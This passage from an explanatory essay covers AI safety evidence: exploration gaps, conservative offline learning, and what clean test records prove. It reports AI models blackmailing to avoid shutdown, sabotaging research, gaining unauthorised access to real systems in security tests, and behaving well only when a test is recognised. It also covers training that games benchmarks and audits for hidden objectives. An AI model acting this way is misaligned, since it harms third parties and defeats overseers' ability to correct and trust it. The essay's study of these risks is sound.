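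Reinforcement learning on language models leaves a similar gap. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, but it can score only the responses the model produces. If the model has a one in 100 million chance of taking some harmful action at each attempt, the action has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a million attempts, so training will probably never penalise it. An unusual situation in deployment could then make the action much more likely.

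Developers have one advantage over the A/B agent because they can reset a simulation. An agent that destroys a simulated company's backups loses only that episode, so its developers can make it try B thousands of times. But if B is harmless in the simulator and catastrophic in reality, those trials will strengthen the agent's false belief that B is safe.

### Learning from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent can't try actions during training. It learns from a fixed record of what others did, such as a hospital's treatment records, so it never sees the result of an action that is missing from the record.

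Suppose 100 actions are missing from the fixed record, each is truly worth 0.5, and the agent's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.75 on average, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of these over a familiar action worth 0.6. If the agent could try the action, it would soon discover the mistake, but it can't do so from the fixed record.

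Many offline methods therefore assume that unfamiliar actions are bad. One approach subtracts from each action's estimated value an amount that shrinks as its number of examples n grows. With a deduction of 0.5/√n, an action that appears 2,500 times in the data loses 0.01, and one that appears four times loses 0.25. An action that never appears gets the lowest possible value.

Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds this pessimism into the training loss. Write Q(s, a) for the estimated value of action a in situation s. The method adds a penalty proportional to

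log( Σ over a of exp Q(s, a) ) − Q(s, the recorded action).

To reduce this penalty, training lowers the estimates for actions that are missing from the record and raises those for recorded actions. If A is in the record and B isn't, A's recorded rewards keep its estimate close to the truth, while no data stop B's estimate from falling. Kumar and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty keeps the learned policy's estimated value from exceeding its true value, but the proof relies on conditions that large networks meet only approximately.

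The method deliberately produces false alarms, which is sensible for an agent that can't check. But the false alarms can persist after the original record is replaced. If developers deploy the agent and use its behaviour as the next training record, B will be missing from that record too. Developers of language models often use a related penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. This penalty also discourages unfamiliar responses, though it includes no estimate of how dangerous they are.

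### Agents that miss what they don't try

Language-model agents can explore too little even without a pessimistic rule. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, studied this with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. They built a system around the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The system writes a program that simulates the game and checks it against everything the agent has seen. It also records what each action has done to each type of object, and gives each combination a priority of

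1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of observations).

A combination tried once has a priority of 1/2. After ten identical results, its priority falls to 1/11, so the record leads the agent towards actions that it has rarely tried or that have given varied results.

Courtis and colleagues then removed this guidance and compared the two versions on 25 games, with up to 2,000 actions per game. The last three rows of the table cover only the nine games in which the versions completed different numbers of levels.

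| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Score for efficiency relative to humans | 78.4% | 58.2% |
| Games completed, out of 25 | 20 | 12 |
| Levels completed, out of 183 | 160 | 126 |
| Different effects discovered | 920 | 449 |
| Discovered effects that the agent's program reproduces | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Repeated action sequences | 6.0% | 14.4% |

The unguided agent could explain nearly everything it saw, but it saw only about half as much as the guided agent. In one game, the guided agent completed seven levels, while the unguided agent completed none because it kept repeating similar sequences and left other interactions untested. In another, the unguided agent tested too little early on and later relied on a false rule in its plans. This resembles lock-in, but the agent had no reason to fear the actions it neglected, and no mistake was permanent because it could restart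 a level.

Random exploration was no substitute, because it produced too little useful evidence and often disrupted the agent's plans once the agent knew enough to make good ones. Guided exploration also wasted effort in some games on questions that turned out not to matter, though Courtis and colleagues point out that an agent often can't know in advance which questions will matter. They acknowledge that a program that fits all past observations may still be wrong about objects the agent has never visited.

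This experiment tested only one model, and newer models have since outperformed it on the benchmark. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues had found a similar habit in smaller models. On slot machines with many arms, the models settled early on an arm that had paid well and left others untried, even when their written reasoning described a better strategy. Further reinforcement learning made them explore more, so the habit is not a fixed property of language models.

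### False beliefs that training puts in

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues trained models on artificial documents that presented a false claim as fact, then tested how firmly the models believed it. They challenged the claim, asked the models to scrutinise their own beliefs, and checked whether the models relied on the claim in loosely related problems. Many of the false beliefs survived, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world were more fragile.

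A model's other knowledge can therefore help correct a false belief, much as an agent that groups B with similar things can become less worried about B when those things prove harmless. But if a false claim fits everything else the model has learned, questioning the model may not expose it.

A correction may not last either. Most deployed models start every conversation with the same weights, so a model that learns during a conversation that B is harmless starts the next one with its old belief, unless it keeps notes or its developers retrain it. The model is then like a new witness in the Babylonian game, who starts with the old superstition.

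### Training on the test

An AI system is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers did not intend, especially harmful ones. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated the cause and tried several remedies in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).

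Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Most of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the dilemmas required the model to act by using software tools. They suggest that in situations safety training doesn't cover well, the model falls back on expectations it learned in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns from a vast amount of text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. They call these expectations the "pretraining prior", although nobody chose the probabilities and the model doesn't update them by Bayes' rule. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

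They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on invented dilemmas similar to those in the tests. The table gives average misbehaviour across three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI avoids the harmful action | about 30 million | 15% |
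| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training directly on such dilemmas cut misbehaviour on them from 22% to 1%, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A model that behaves well in general and one that behaves well only in dilemmas like these would both score close to zero on the test, so a low score is not strong evidence of safety. The audits could distinguish the two models because they covered other situations.

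The model that learned from advice did better in the audits. In its training data, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so its good score on the tests is evidence that its training carries over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models.

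### What a clean record proves

Developers face a similar problem when they judge a model by its record. Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the probability of such a record is

(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰,

which equals 0.05 when q is about 0.001. The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, in the statistical sense that a model with a higher rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

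That rate still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the developers would need about three million tests without a failure.

The bound also depends on how the developers tested. If the 3,000 tests are 100 scenarios with 30 trivial variations each, and the variations never change the result, the developers have only 100 independent trials and the bound rises to 3%. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the bound is 0.2%. If 1% of situations in deployment are unlike any of the tests, the model could fail in all of them, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%.

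Good statistics can't remove that last problem. The table shows how a developer who starts with three hypotheses should revise their probabilities given the record.

| Hypothesis | Probability before the tests | Chance of 3,000 clean tests | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is safe everywhere | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |
| It fails in 1% of ordinary situations | 0.10 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | practically 0 |
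| It fails only in situations that no test includes | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |

The tests eliminate the second hypothesis, but the odds between the other two stay at 8 to 1 because both predict the same record. The third also becomes slightly more probable. Bayes' rule applies exactly here because the calculation concerns how the developer should weigh evidence and does not depend on how the network learns.

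Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It argues that unknown, severe misalignment of the pervasive kind is "very unlikely", and that the expected harm from the context-specific kind is low. It acknowledges that context-specific misalignment may be harder to find than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A misaligned model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass any number of recognisable tests.

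A clean record can also result from an incomplete search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions wrongly stated that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. The second search is much better evidence than the first, though a Claude model may overlook some of the same things that another Claude model gets wrong.

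A safeguard can also fail unnoticed. A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. As a result, the company revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk to be less favourable. During the gap, people who relied on the classifier were falsely reassured, and nothing in their own records showed otherwise.

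### Why METR agreed, and what it doubted

METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, reviewed Anthropic's case in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, up from very low in an earlier report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

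If a model can't carry out an attack, it can't do so even in situations that nobody has tested. A record of good behaviour doesn't give the same assurance, because a model that behaved well in a thousand situations may still behave badly in the next. But the argument from inability assumes that tests reveal what a model can do. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists the possibility that it is wrong among the report's limitations. The argument from inability also becomes weaker as models become more capable.

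Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The less likely the methods are to detect a high risk, the weaker the evidence a verdict of "low" provides. Nobody knows the real percentages, but as an invented example, suppose the methods lead to a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also do so 60% of the time when the risk is high, the verdict raises the odds of low risk by a factor of only 1.6. If they do so only 5% of the time when the risk is high, it raises the odds by a factor of 19.

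The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. Some examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) considered an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Public use exposes a model to situations that testers have not thought of, so it can provide evidence against hypotheses that laboratory tests don't address. However, weeks of use are evidence only against failures that would appear in that time and be noticed, and this evidence comes too late to inform the decision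 to release the model.

More access does not necessarily produce more decisive evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

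### Can a forecast of catastrophe be wrong?

The belief that deploying a sufficiently capable AI system would be catastrophic can go untested, just like the belief that it would be safe. If everyone acts on the belief in catastrophe, nobody will deploy such a system or see whether the belief was true. But companies keep deploying more capable systems, and people disagree about what to conclude from the lack of a catastrophe so far.

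Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a record of harmless deployments shows little about safety, because they would expect the same record right up to the disaster. In their view, developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but the methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough, with no second try if they fail.

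Matthew Barnett and two colleagues at the company Mechanize criticised the book in a 2025 essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The objection in their title is serious. If the theory is equally compatible with AI systems behaving well or badly, neither kind of behaviour can support it. Someone could also tell a story of delayed disaster about almost any technology, so a society that gave up every technology with an unrefuted story of this kind would give up nearly all of them.

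One reply is that a belief can be correct even if the only decisive test would be fatal. The belief that a much stronger system would be safe has passed no more tests than the belief that it would be catastrophic, so neither side can treat its starting point as the default. If both beliefs predict harmless results from weaker systems, their relative odds depend on other grounds, such as a theory of how training shapes goals or experience with similar systems.

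Forecasts with dates are easier to test. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% per year and another at 1%. Five years without a catastrophe favour the second forecaster by 2.9 to 1, and ten years by 8.4 to 1. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, it is disputable how much survivors should infer from such a record, as with the travellers' reports from the mountain pass. A forecast that ties the catastrophe to a level of ability instead of a date can't be tested this way until AI systems reach that level, which is a good reason to ask the forecaster to define the level precisely.

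Another approach is to look for evidence that doesn't require a disaster. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about safety are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may have taught the models to game them. She wants outside investigators to turn broad worries into specific hypotheses, look for many kinds of evidence about each, and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then try the same safety practices, and scientists who don't profit from faster development could draw their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work.

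An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, illustrates what such evidence can settle. The institute gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against misuse off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

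Suppose one forecaster had predicted such actions in 20% of runs and another in 2%. If the runs were independent, the result would favour the first by about a million to one. Runs of the same model on the same exercise are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real factor would be smaller, though still large. This comparison would apply only if both forecasters had stated their numbers in advance. Two people who had both expected 20% could still disagree about catastrophe, because one might see the actions as an overeager attempt to finish the exercise and the other as an early form of something much worse. To test that disagreement, they would have to find another observation on which their predictions differ.

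Researchers can also test the methods meant to reveal danger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

Experiments of this kind give a rough detection rate, which makes a clean audit informative. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and audits detect 90% of such flaws, a clean audit reduces that chance to 1.1%. With a detection rate of 50%, the chance falls only to 5.3%. But researchers can measure the detection rate only for flaws they know how to plant, and it may be much lower for flaws nobody has imagined.
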